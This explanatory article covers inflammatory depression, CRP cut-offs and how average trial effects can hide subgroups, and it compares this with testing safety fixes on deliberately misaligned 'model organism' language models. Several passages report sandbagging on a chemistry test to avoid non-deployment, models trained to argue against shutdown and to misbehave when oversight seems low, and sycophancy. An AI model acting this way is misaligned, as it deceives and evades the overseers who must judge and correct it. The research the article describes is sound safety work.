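# Inflammatory Depression, Treatment Trials Stratified by Mechanism, and the Testing of AI Safety Interventions

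## Depression, inflammation and misaligned AI models: the background

Depression is a psychiatric disorder of persistent low mood, lost interest and other mental and bodily symptoms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroinflammatory Mechanisms in Depression*, estimate that about 4.7% of the world's population has a depressive episode in any twelve months. Some of these people also have raised levels of inflammation in their blood. If inflammation helps to cause their depression, an anti-inflammatory drug might relieve it but do nothing for patients whose depression has another cause. This raises the general question of whether one outward condition can have several causes, so that a remedy for one of them looks useless when researchers test it on everyone with the condition. The best-known case is a 2013 trial of the anti-inflammatory antibody infliximab, which found no overall benefit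 but did find that patients with high inflammation responded differently from those with low inflammation.

The same question comes up in artificial intelligence. Developers test methods for removing unwanted behavior from AI models, and two models may show the same behavior for different internal reasons. A method that fixes one model but not the other will look mediocre on average, and developers can't tell why from the average alone.

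### A diagnosis made from symptoms

Clinicians diagnose depression using the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), whose criteria are based on symptoms rather than blood tests or brain scans. It lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia), change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death. To qualify, a patient must have at least five of them over at least two weeks, including depressed mood or anhedonia.

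This rule admits very different patients. There are 256 ways to pick five or more symptoms from nine, and 29 of those contain neither depressed mood nor anhedonia, which leaves 227 ways to qualify. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* gives that figure and cites a sample of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients in which 170 of the 227 combinations occurred. It also notes that two patients may not share a single symptom. Any two patients must have at least one criterion in common, but several criteria cover opposite complaints, such as insomnia and oversleeping. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study that counted symptoms more finely and found 1,030 distinct profiles among 3,703 people with the diagnosis, an average of 3.6 people per profile.

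*Neuroactive Steroids and GABAergic Involvement in the Neuroendocrine Dysfunction* suggests that the definition of depression may cover numerous disorders with different underlying biology. The evidence supports no stronger claim, since varied symptoms don't prove varied causes. The same infection can give one person a cough and another a fever, and two patients with identical complaints can have different illnesses.

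The DSM may eventually take more account of biology. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers on how to redesign the manual, and Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) lists inflammatory subtypes of depression among the candidate biological signals. But none of these markers has yet been validated enough for routine use, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*.

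### Cytokines and C-reactive protein

Cytokines are proteins that cells release to signal to one another, especially during an immune response. Two of them, interleukin 6 (IL-6) and tumor necrosis factor (TNF), appear throughout the depression literature. The liver makes C-reactive protein (CRP) partly in response to IL-6, and the level of CRP in the blood rises during infection or inflammation.

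On average, people with depression have modestly more of all three, though the size of the gap varies from study to study. *Inflammatory models of depression in rodents and humans* (Markov, Zozulya and Dolotov, 2026) reports one comparison in which mean CRP was 1.3 mg/L in healthy volunteers and 2.5 mg/L in untreated patients, and another in which the means were 2.1 and 2.4 mg/L. Cytokine levels in depressed patients are typically 1.4 to 2 times those of healthy people, whereas in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, TNF can rise about tenfold. Researchers therefore call the inflammation in depression "low-grade".

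The threshold for low-grade inflammation is largely a matter of convention. The usual cutoffs come from cardiology, where the American Heart Association treats CRP below 1 mg/L as a sign of low cardiovascular risk, 1 to 3 mg/L as moderate and above 3 mg/L as high. Psychiatric researchers adopted this scheme, and most count a patient as inflamed above 3 mg/L. Some use a lower cutoff of 1 mg/L. A higher cutoff, 5 mg/L, became prominent because of the 2013 infliximab trial.

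The choice of CRP cutoff strongly affects which patients count as inflamed. Markov and colleagues report that 21–27% of depressed patients are above 3 mg/L, compared with 7.4–16.8% of healthy people. With a cutoff of 1 mg/L, 54 of the 97 patients who took omega-3 fatty acids in *Kynurenine pathway metabolites are increased in inflammatory depression* were in the inflamed group. The lower cutoff includes many patients whose CRP would be unremarkable in other people, since even the healthy volunteers' mean of 1.3 mg/L is above it.

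CRP is popular because it is convenient. *The Role of Inflammatory Markers as Predictors of Response to Antidepressants* points out that hospitals and clinics already measure it routinely, so a psychiatrist could use it without a new test or a specialist referral. But CRP indicates inflammation anywhere in the body, whatever the cause, so a reading of 4 mg/L could reflect obesity, gum disease or last week's cold. It is also measured in the blood, and Li and colleagues caution that inflammation in the blood is only indirect evidence of inflammation in the brain. In a depressed patient with raised CRP, inflammation may have helped cause the depression, or the two may be unrelated.

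That ambiguity carries over to the term "inflammatory depression", which usually means depression with CRP above 3 mg/L. Worrell, Baune and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-inflammatories for depression*, regard it as a genuine subtype whose patients are less willing to work for rewards, have more fatigue, worse sleep and appetite problems, more obesity and a more chronic illness, and respond less well to ordinary antidepressants. However, Markov and colleagues cite a nationally representative community survey in which CRP was associated with fatigue but not with anhedonia, sleep or appetite. Many of the survey's participants would not have had a clinical diagnosis. Markov and colleagues also stress that psychiatry has no agreed criteria for low-grade inflammation. For now, the term reliably describes a blood result in a depressed person, but it is disputed whether it also names a separate illness.

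### Trials, scales and effect sizes

Many patients in a depression trial would improve even without the drug being tested. People tend to enter trials when they feel at their worst, episodes often lift by themselves, and regular attention from a research team can help. To find out whether the drug itself relieves depression, investigators randomly assign patients to either the drug or a placebo, an inert treatment that looks the same. Ideally, neither the patients nor the people rating them know who got which. If the drug group improves more, by a margin too large to put down to chance, the drug is the likely reason. This design is standard. In *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023) pooled 232 such trials, with 57,313 participants, from submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration alone.

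Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If inflammation drives the illness in a fifth of depressed patients, it will do so in roughly a fifth of each group. But randomization doesn't identify which cause each patient has.

Improvement means a change in a score, and three scales account for most of the scores in this field.

| Scale | Who rates | Items | Range |
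|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D), 17-item version | Clinician | 17, most scored 0–4 or 0–2 | 0 to about 50 |
| Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) | Clinician | 10, scored 0–6 | 0–60 |
| Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II) | Patient | 21, scored 0–3 | 0–63 |

Higher scores mean worse depression on all three. Trials often also convert the HAM-D score into a yes-or-no result. *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone App–Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* uses the common definitions, in which "response" is a fall of at least 50% from the starting score and "remission" is a final score of 7 or less. Severity labels are less settled. A HAM-D score of 20 is moderate depression by the bands in *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Testing on Personalised Treatment Plans for Depression* and severe depression by those in *The Effects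 of Adding Art Therapy to Ongoing Antidepressant Treatment*. Because each scale is a sum, two patients can have the same total with different symptoms, such as insomnia and weight loss in one and guilt and despair in the other.

A point on one scale isn't worth a point on another. Furukawa, Reijnders and colleagues (2019), in *Translating the BDI and BDI-II into the HAMD and vice versa*, matched scores across scales by percentile rank to get around this. The more usual solution is the standardized effect size, which expresses the benefit of a drug in units of the spread between patients:

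effect size = (mean improvement on drug − mean improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

In an invented trial, patients on the drug improve by 10 HAM-D points on average, patients on placebo improve by 8, and the standard deviation of the changes is 8 points. The effect size is (10 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0.25. If the trial had instead used the BDI-II and found a gap of 3 points with a standard deviation of 12, the effect size would also be 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the subtraction in this order, a negative value means that the placebo group did better. The two-point gap is an average, so it would be the same whether every patient improved by two extra points or a quarter of them improved by eight extra points and the rest by none.

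### Misaligned models and model organisms

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and no engineer writes by hand. The model is trained first to imitate an enormous body of text, then to produce more of the answers that score well on human feedback and other reward signals. Developers shape this training but don't specify the mechanisms that form inside the model, and often they can't say which mechanism produced a given answer.

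*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a model misaligned when its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. The divergence can be trivial or serious. A model may agree with whatever the user believes, which researchers call sycophancy. In one experiment that CSIS describes, a model taking a chemistry test came across a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it scored too well, and then deliberately answered some questions wrong.

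A safety intervention is anything meant to remove or reduce such behavior. It can be more training on better answers, a direct edit to the model's internal workings, or an instruction in the prompt. Testing an intervention requires models that reliably misbehave, so researchers deliberately train models to show a particular misaligned behavior in order to study it. These models are called model organisms, a term from biology. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, who leads some of this work at the AI company, compares the method to studying a disease in mice.

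*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such organisms, all trained from one open model, Qwen3-8B. One argues against shutting down AI systems, another endorses flawed arguments, and a third does about 25–60% of a list of tasks and then stops. Each misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each also has a control, trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. The control serves partly as a placebo group, because a difference between the two models must come from the planted behavior and not from the extra training itself.

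Researchers considered testing remedies from early on. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic, imagined building many models that behave well in training but pursue a different goal once in use. The post argued that if a standard training method removed the deception from all of them, that would be evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice. The result is much harder to interpret if the method works on only some of the models, and this is where the parallel with depression begins.

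Suppose two models both confirm users' wrong answers. The first does so because its weights don't encode the right answers. The second model's weights do encode them, but another mechanism steers its output toward agreement. Teaching the missing facts should fix the first model but leave the second unchanged. The behavior is the same in both models, but its internal realization, the mechanism that produces it, is different.

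Philosophers call the general idea multiple realizability, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* defines as the idea that things of one type can be made real by things of two or more different types. The standard example is pain. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain could not be identical to any one kind of brain state, because humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel it despite having very different nervous systems.

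Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several training methods to plant eight false facts about baking cakes in small language models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two of these models that showed the planted behavior equally often, about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other fell into repeating itself. Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate calculations into the words they make most likely. Words connected with the planted behavior appeared more often in the model that answered normally.

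This pair shows that equal behavior can accompany different internal readings. It doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ, since the same mechanism might be easier to read in the less damaged model.

An old objection to multiple realizability also applies here. The philosopher Nick Zangwill, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* summarizes, doubted that anyone had shown that different species share the same mental states, because their states have different causes and effects on all but the coarsest description. The same doubt applies to the cake models, which behave alike on cakes but differently in ordinary conversation. Models can only be said to behave alike on a particular set of prompts. A commenter on the Anthropic post gave the example of a model trained only on very easy math problems, which might learn to answer as well as it can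 or to answer as a seventh grader would. Nobody could tell the two apart on easy problems, but on hard ones the second would start making a seventh grader's mistakes.

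## How an average effect can hide who benefits

The main result of a depression trial is usually an average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between the treated and control groups over everyone in the trial. If the patients fall into groups that respond differently, the average depends on the size of each group and on how much it gains:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

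The shares add up to 1. The groups can be patients with different causes of depression or AI models with different causes of misbehavior. The invented cases below show how misleading the average can be, with effects given in standard deviations.

| Case | One group | The other group | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 30% gain 0.5 | 70% gain nothing | 0.15 |
| Cancellation | 30% gain 0.5 | 70% lose 0.2 | 0.01 |
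| Dominance | 95% gain 0.5 | 5% lose 1.0 | 0.425 |

When a drug acts on only one cause of a disease, averaging over all patients nearly always dilutes its effect. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab attacks HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers make in excess. The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), reports that trastuzumab lengthened survival by about five months in patients whose metastatic cancer made excess HER2. If the other three quarters gained nothing, the average over all patients would be 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 months. The FDA puts the average at less than two months and adds that a benefit this small might have made approval hard to support, because the drug can damage the heart. Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007), in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design*, warn that trials open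 to all patients can miss effective cancer drugs for this reason.

When opposite effects cancel out, the average is close to zero even though the drug affects everybody. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine*, call this qualitative heterogeneity: the treatment is better than the alternative for some patients and worse for others. Heterogeneity is quantitative if the treatment is better for everyone but by varying amounts. The difference matters to a doctor because a drug that helps some patients by 0.5 and others by 0.2 is still worth giving to both groups if the side effects are acceptable.

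When the majority dominates the average, the trial looks like a success. An average of 0.425 is close to what the majority gains, and in a trial of 126 patients only about six would belong to the group that gets much worse, three of them on the drug. Slides from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI, 2007) repeat a comparison with refrigerators, in which customers would expect refunds if a new model hurt 7% of them and failed to work for another third, even though it would have worked for about 60%.

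### Prognostic and predictive markers

To find the groups, investigators need a marker they can measure before treatment, such as CRP. *Pharmaco-multiomics in major depressive disorder* (Baune, 2026) defines a prognostic marker as one that predicts how patients will fare whatever the treatment, and a predictive marker as one that identifies who gains more from one treatment than from another. A marker can be either, both or neither. The table gives an invented example of each, in points of improvement on a depression scale.

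| | Not prognostic | Prognostic |
|---|---|---|
| Not predictive | Marker-high: drug 9, placebo 7. Marker-low: drug 9, placebo 7 | Marker-high: drug 11, placebo 9. Marker-low: drug 8, placebo 6 |
| Predictive | Marker-high: drug 11, placebo 8. Marker-low: drug 8, placebo 8 | Marker-high: drug 9, placebo 5. Marker-low: drug 9, placebo 9 |

Suppose a trial gave everyone the drug. Marker-high patients would improve by 11 points and marker-low patients by 8, whether the marker was purely prognostic or purely predictive. Yet the drug adds two points for everybody if the marker is prognostic, and three points for marker-high patients and nothing for the rest if it is predictive. Only a placebo group can distinguish the two cases. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of bladder cancer treatment, holds that a high response rate among marker-positive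 patients in a trial without controls "demonstrates nothing about prediction".

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a useful marker. When the marker is both prognostic and predictive, both groups in the table improve by 9 points on the drug. Without a placebo group, investigators would not see that only marker-high patients benefit from the drug. This could easily happen with inflammation, since Worrell and colleagues describe inflamed patients as harder to treat with ordinary antidepressants.

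A purely prognostic marker can still help a doctor decide whom to treat. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that for treatments without a specific molecular target, prognosis often matters more than any difference in response, because patients care about absolute benefit. In the FDA's example, a treatment that halves the risk of death lowers it from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The relative effect is the same, but the absolute benefit is ten times as large in the high-risk group. Whether the effect differs between groups therefore depends on the scale. Most depression trials compare points of improvement, so in those trials a marker is predictive if the number of points gained over placebo varies with it.

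Investigators also have to define the groups by measurements taken before treatment starts. If they compare patients whose CRP fell during the trial with those whose CRP didn't, they lose the protection of random assignment. For the same reason, the FDA says investigators can't exclude patients from the analysis afterwards for not taking their pills, because whether patients take their pills is related to their outcomes even when the pills are placebos.

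A drug can improve a marker without helping patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were known to be associated with sudden death. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 70% were randomized to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Mortality was more than twice as high among those who stayed on the drugs.

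### Testing for an interaction

A treatment-by-marker interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (drug − placebo in marker-high patients) − (drug − placebo in marker-low patients)

For the purely prognostic marker in the table, this is (11 − 9) − (8 − 6) = 0. For the purely predictive marker it is (11 − 8) − (8 − 8) = 3. An interaction test checks whether the observed value is further from zero than chance would readily explain.

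Many investigators test the drug against placebo in each group separately, find a statistically significant benefit in only one, and conclude that the drug works only in that group. This doesn't follow. A result is usually called significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the drug did nothing, is below 0.05. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most people regard as very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most people ignore. The estimates behind them are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. But if the two estimates are equally precise, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of either one. The difference is therefore only about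 1.1 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.28 and isn't good evidence that the two effects differ.

The shortcut also fails often. Suppose a drug works equally well in two groups of equal size, and the trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. Each group contains half the patients, so the standard error of its estimated effect is √2 times that of the whole trial, and its chance of reaching significance is only about 51%. About half the time, exactly one group will reach significance, and the drug will appear to work only in that group.

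In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in which the effect did not differ between groups. Interaction tests falsely indicated a difference 5% of the time, the expected rate at the usual threshold. Testing each group separately did so in 7–66% of cases, depending on whether the drug had an overall effect. The most common false finding was a benefit in one group only.

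Researchers have been slow to adopt interaction tests, which check whether a treatment's effect differs between subgroups. Wang and colleagues examined 97 trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in a single year. Of the 59 with subgroup analyses, only 16 used interaction tests for all of them. In 15 trials, researchers claimed that the effect differed between patients, but four of those claims were based only on separate tests within subgroups.

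### How many patients each question needs

Suppose 30% of depressed patients have high levels of an inflammatory marker and improve by 0.5 standard deviations on a drug, while the rest don't improve at all. The average effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. How many patients would a trial need to detect this effect?

With N patients in two equal arms, each arm has N/2. In units of the standard deviation, the variance of each arm's mean is 2/N, the variance of the difference between the arms is 4/N, and the standard error is therefore 2/√N. An estimate is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, then, the true effect d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

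d = 2.8 × 2/√N, so N = (5.6/d)² ≈ 31.4/d²

An enriched trial, which enrolls only marker-high patients, needs 31.4/0.5², or about 126 patients, to detect an effect of 0.5. Investigators would have to screen about 126/0.3 = 420 people to find them. An all-comers trial, which enrolls patients whatever their marker value, needs 31.4/0.15², or about 1,395 patients, to detect an effect of 0.15. The all-comers trial is eleven times as large because the ratio of the two sizes is 1 divided by the square of the marker-high share. For the same reason, an FDA table gives a ratio of 16 when a quarter of patients are marker-positive and the others gain nothing.

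The interaction is the difference between the treatment effects in the two marker groups, so its variance is the sum of their variances. With 0.3N patients in the marker-high group and 0.7N in the marker-low group, that sum is 4/(0.3N) + 4/(0.7N) = 4/(0.21N). Detecting a difference of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 therefore requires N = 31.4/(0.21 × 0.5²), or about 598 patients.

The interaction can take fewer patients to detect than the average effect, although statisticians usually warn of the reverse. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers two equal groups in which the drug has effects of 25 and 15. The interaction is 10, half the average of 20, and its standard error is twice as large, so the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large. If the effects are 30 and 10, the multiplier is 4. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction and the average need the same number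 of patients. This last case is pure dilution, in which the drug does nothing for some patients, and the interaction becomes easier to detect than the average when fewer than half the patients benefit.

This advantage depends on how little the marker-low patients gain. If they gain 0.25 instead of nothing, the average effect rises to 0.325 and the all-comers trial shrinks to about 297 patients. The interaction falls to 0.25, and detecting it takes about 2,390 patients. A researcher planning a trial can't know which case is true, because the effect in marker-low patients is what is in dispute.

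All these figures assume that the marker sorts patients perfectly. If two fifths of the marker-high patients had raised CRP because of obesity or a recent cold, and gained nothing from the drug, the effect in an enriched trial would drop from 0.5 to 0.3. The trial would need about 349 patients rather than 126.

Most trials are too small to reliably detect an interaction, meaning a difference in treatment effect between subgroups. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. In Gelman's example, where the interaction is half that size, the power is 10%. A non-significant interaction test in such a trial is therefore very weak evidence that everyone responds alike.

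A significant result can also mislead. With 60 patients and the 30% split, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.56, so only an estimate above 1.1 would count as significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be more than twice the true interaction of 0.5, and a researcher who used it to plan the next trial would enroll far too few patients.

### What each design can answer

A marker-stratified trial enrolls both marker-high and marker-low patients and randomizes within each group. Investigators can choose between this design, the all-comers design and the enriched design, depending on which of three questions they want to answer.

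| Design | Question it can answer | Patients needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All-comers | Does the drug help depressed patients on average? | About 1,395 |
| Enriched | Does the drug help marker-high patients? | About 126, from 420 screened |
| Marker-stratified | Does the benefit differ between marker-high and marker-low patients? | About 598 |

An all-comers trial suits a doctor who will give the drug to every patient without testing for the marker. If investigators measure the marker beforehand, they can also estimate the interaction, but the mix of marker-high and marker-low patients depends on who enrolls. A stratified trial lets investigators set that mix. Enrolling equal numbers of each would cut the total in the example from 598 to about 502, but would require screening about 837 people to find enough marker-high patients.

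The enriched trial costs less because it enrolls only marker-high patients. It can show that the drug works in them, but not whether it works better in them than in other patients. The FDA accepts the design when it is already clear that marker-negative patients won't respond, or when treating them would be too risky. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* likewise calls for compelling biological evidence, and cites trastuzumab, whose developers randomized only patients with HER2-positive tumors.

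A heart failure treatment described by the FDA illustrates both the strength and the drawback of testing a treatment only in the group that seems to benefit. Two trials of isosorbide dinitrate with hydralazine had found no overall benefit, but later analysis of the data suggested that the combination helped black patients. Investigators then ran a third trial with 1,050 patients, all of whom identified themselves as black. The trial succeeded, and the FDA approved the treatment only for black patients. The earlier trials had also suggested an effect in white patients, perhaps a third as large, but it was never confirmed because that would have taken 16,000 patients.

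The FDA encourages companies to include some marker-negative patients when the cut-off or those patients' response is uncertain. Both are uncertain for CRP in depression, which makes the stratified design the natural choice. But a stratified trial can still include too few marker-low patients to show whether they benefit less. Companies usually enroll enough marker-high patients for adequate power in that group and add fewer marker-low patients. With 60 marker-low patients, the 95% confidence interval around their effect would extend about 0.5 in each direction, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a benefit as large as the one in marker-high patients.

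None of these designs shows whether testing patients is worthwhile in practice. To find out, investigators randomize patients to marker-guided or ordinary care. Baune describes one such trial in depression, PRIME Care, which enrolled 1,944 adults and used genetic tests of drug metabolism. Remission was 2.8 percentage points more common with testing over 24 weeks, but the difference was no longer significant at week 24. No trial of this kind has shown a benefit from testing for a marker of inflammation.

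### Cut-offs and subgroups chosen from the data

Each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug affects everyone equally and investigators run ten independent interaction tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Wang and colleagues cite a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women that examined four kinds of fracture across 15 patient characteristics, for a total of 60 analyses. The trial's investigators pointed out that up to three would probably be significant by chance alone. Planning the analyses in advance lets readers count them but doesn't remove this problem.

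Readers often can't tell how many analyses investigators thought of after seeing the data. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, caricatures the process with a researcher who gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, then splits the sample at the median of the fathers' ages and gets 0.048. The risk is especially high in a trial with no overall effect, because a subgroup finding may be the only positive result to report.

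Choosing a cut-off is a less obvious form of the same problem. CRP is continuous, so a researcher can divide patients at 1, 3 or 5 mg/L, or at any value in between. A researcher who tries all three and reports the best result has run three tests. The tests overlap because they use the same patients, so the false-positive rate is between 5% and the 14% that three independent tests would give. Searching every possible value raises the rate further.

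High cut-offs also make estimates less reliable, because few patients lie above them. If ten patients in a trial are above the cut-off, five on the drug and five on placebo, the standard error of the drug's estimated effect in that group is 2/√10, or about 0.63 standard deviations. A drug that does nothing would seem to help or harm them by more than that about a third of the time. A researcher who looks for the cut-off with the most striking effect is therefore likely to pick a high one, which is a reason to be cautious about the infliximab trial's cut-off of 5 mg/L.

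Researchers can look for a cut-off in several legitimate ways. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* explains that cancer researchers usually settle the cut-off before the final trial. Jiang and colleagues propose a design for cases where that isn't possible, and the FDA allows a trial to change its cut-off midway if the plan specifies the change in advance and controls the false-positive rate. The simplest method is to take a cut-off from one trial and test it, unchanged, in another. Baune reports that the record on this is poor for CRP in depression, with promising subgroup results but null prospective trials, and cut-offs that differ from study to study.

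## Evidence that inflammation contributes to some depressions

### How many depressed patients have raised CRP

In the worked example above, 30% of depressed patients had high levels of an inflammatory marker, which is close to the usual estimate for CRP. *Prevalence of low-grade inflammation in depression* (Osimo, Baxter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 30 studies of 11,813 depressed patients and found that 27% had CRP above 3 mg/L. The share ranged from 0% to 60% across studies, so the average is a poor estimate for any one clinic.

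Many people who aren't depressed also have raised CRP. In 17 studies that compared patients with matched controls, 24% of the patients and 16% of the controls had CRP above 3 mg/L. The pooled odds ratio, which divides the odds of raised CRP among patients by the odds among controls, was 1.46. If inflammation caused the whole of this excess, about (1.46 − 1)/1.46, or 32%, of the patients above 3 mg/L would not have become depressed without it. That is roughly 8% of all depressed patients. This calculation treats the odds ratio as a ratio of risks and leaves out patients in whom inflammation worsened depression but didn't start it. Even so, it suggests that many patients with raised CRP would be depressed even without inflammation.

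If only 32% of the marker-high patients in the earlier example benefited from the drug, the enriched trial would need about 1,200 patients rather than 126.

Infections add to the uncertainty. Researchers usually take CRP above 10 mg/L as a sign of a current infection, and in the nine studies that excluded such patients, only 16% of the depressed patients were above 3 mg/L. In the five matched-control studies that made the same exclusion, 13% of patients and 10% of controls were above 3 mg/L, too small a difference to rule out chance. But Bernier, Mungo and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Change in Anhedonia, Major Depression and Low-Grade Inflammation*, applied the same exclusion to 496 depressed patients at a Belgian sleep laboratory and still found 30% above 3 mg/L. Obesity may be part of the reason, since 38% of these patients were obese.

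### Body weight

Fat tissue contains many macrophages, immune cells that release IL-6 and so raise CRP. Obesity can also lower mood for reasons unrelated to cytokines, such as pain, poor sleep or other people's contempt. Depressed people could therefore have higher CRP on average even if inflammation had no effect on mood.

Chamberlain, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment-resistant depression and peripheral C-reactive protein*, tried to remove the influence of weight. They measured CRP in 198 British patients and 54 healthy volunteers, none of whom had a medical disorder likely to affect it. CRP rose with body mass index (BMI), with a correlation of 0.56. They then predicted each person's CRP from BMI and compared the differences between measured and predicted levels.

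| Group | Patients | Excess over healthy volunteers after BMI correction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed despite an antidepressant (treatment-resistant) | 102 | 0.47 |
| Well on an antidepressant | 48 | 0.29 |
| Depressed and not on an antidepressant | 48 | 0.18 |

Only the first excess was statistically significant, and Chamberlain and colleagues concluded that CRP is highest in treatment-resistant depression. But the study's evidence that treatment-resistant patients have more inflammation than other depressed patients is weaker than its evidence that they have more than healthy people. Treatment-resistant and untreated patients differed in CRP by 0.29 standard deviations, only about 1.7 times the standard error of that difference. The share of patients with CRP above 3 mg/L did not differ significantly between the three groups, and CRP did not rise with the number of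 failed treatments.

In larger samples, adjusting for weight weakens the association but doesn't eliminate it. Milaneschi, Kappelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Association of inflammation with depression and anxiety*, analyzed data from 147,478 people in the UK Biobank health study and 2,905 in a Dutch study of depression and anxiety. Before adjustment for BMI, each one-unit increase in log CRP was associated with 25% higher odds of a change in appetite, 12% higher odds of fatigue and 6% higher odds of depressed mood. After adjustment, the figures were 2%, 6% and 3%. Osimo and colleagues found that raised CRP was still more common in patients than in controls in studies that matched the two groups on BMI, with an odds ratio of 1.59.

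These corrections can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Adjusting for BMI does this if obesity causes depression through inflammation. The true association probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, but Milaneschi and colleagues warn that either could be biased, because BMI may be partly a cause and partly a result of inflammation and depression.

Depression might raise inflammation rather than result from it. Studies that measure inflammation before depression help rule this out. *Antidepressant activity of anti-cytokine treatment* (Kappelmann, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) cites a British birth cohort in which children with higher IL-6 at age 9 had more depressive symptoms at 18. A poor or unhappy childhood could still have caused both the higher IL-6 and the later symptoms.

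### Raising inflammation on purpose

The most direct way to test whether inflammation lowers mood is to induce inflammation. Doctors did this unintentionally when they treated hepatitis C with interferon-alpha, which strongly stimulates the release of cytokines. Estimates of how many patients became depressed range from a quarter to a half. *Inflammation Causes Mood Changes Through Alterations in Subgenual Cingulate Activity* (Harrison, Brydon and colleagues, 2009) reports that fatigue, slowed movement, poor appetite and poor sleep usually appear within two weeks, while low mood and loss of pleasure develop between the first and third months. These patients had full depressive episodes, but they also already had a chronic infection.

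Endotoxin, a component of bacterial cell walls, affects healthy volunteers within hours. The review *Dietary fibre and the gut–brain axis* describes an experiment in which larger doses produced larger rises in IL-6 and TNF, along with more anxiety and worse mood. This graded response is good evidence of causation. However, endotoxin also causes fever and physical symptoms, so volunteers may guess they have received it, and feeling ill is unpleasant in itself.

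Typhoid vaccine avoids this problem because it provokes a milder response without fever. In a randomized, double-blind crossover study, Harrison and colleagues gave 16 healthy men the vaccine in one session and a saline placebo in the other. IL-6 rose more after the vaccine. Three hours after the vaccine, the men's overall mood had worsened (one-tailed p = 0.041), whereas the change after the placebo was not significant. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, and testing the two sessions separately doesn't show that the vaccine lowered mood more than the placebo did. Most of the change came from confusion and fatigue, and scores for depressed feelings hardly changed.

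The men also looked at faces in a brain scanner. Those whose mood fell most had the strongest responses in the subgenual anterior cingulate, a region that surgeons have stimulated electrically to treat depression. As mood fell, activity in this region also became less closely coupled with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. These are correlations among 16 people, and the mood effect does not appear consistently. Markov and colleagues note that other investigators saw IL-6 rise after the vaccine with no change in mood, and that none of them followed volunteers for more than eight hours.

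The vaccine roughly doubles IL-6, an increase about as large as the excess in depressed patients. Of the provocations, it best matches depression in strength and has the weakest effect on mood, but the inflammation it causes lasts for hours, while depression lasts for months. Interferon treatment is closer to depression in duration, and it does cause the illness. No experiment has matched both strength and duration by keeping healthy people at a CRP of 4 mg/L for half a year.

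### Genes as a natural experiment

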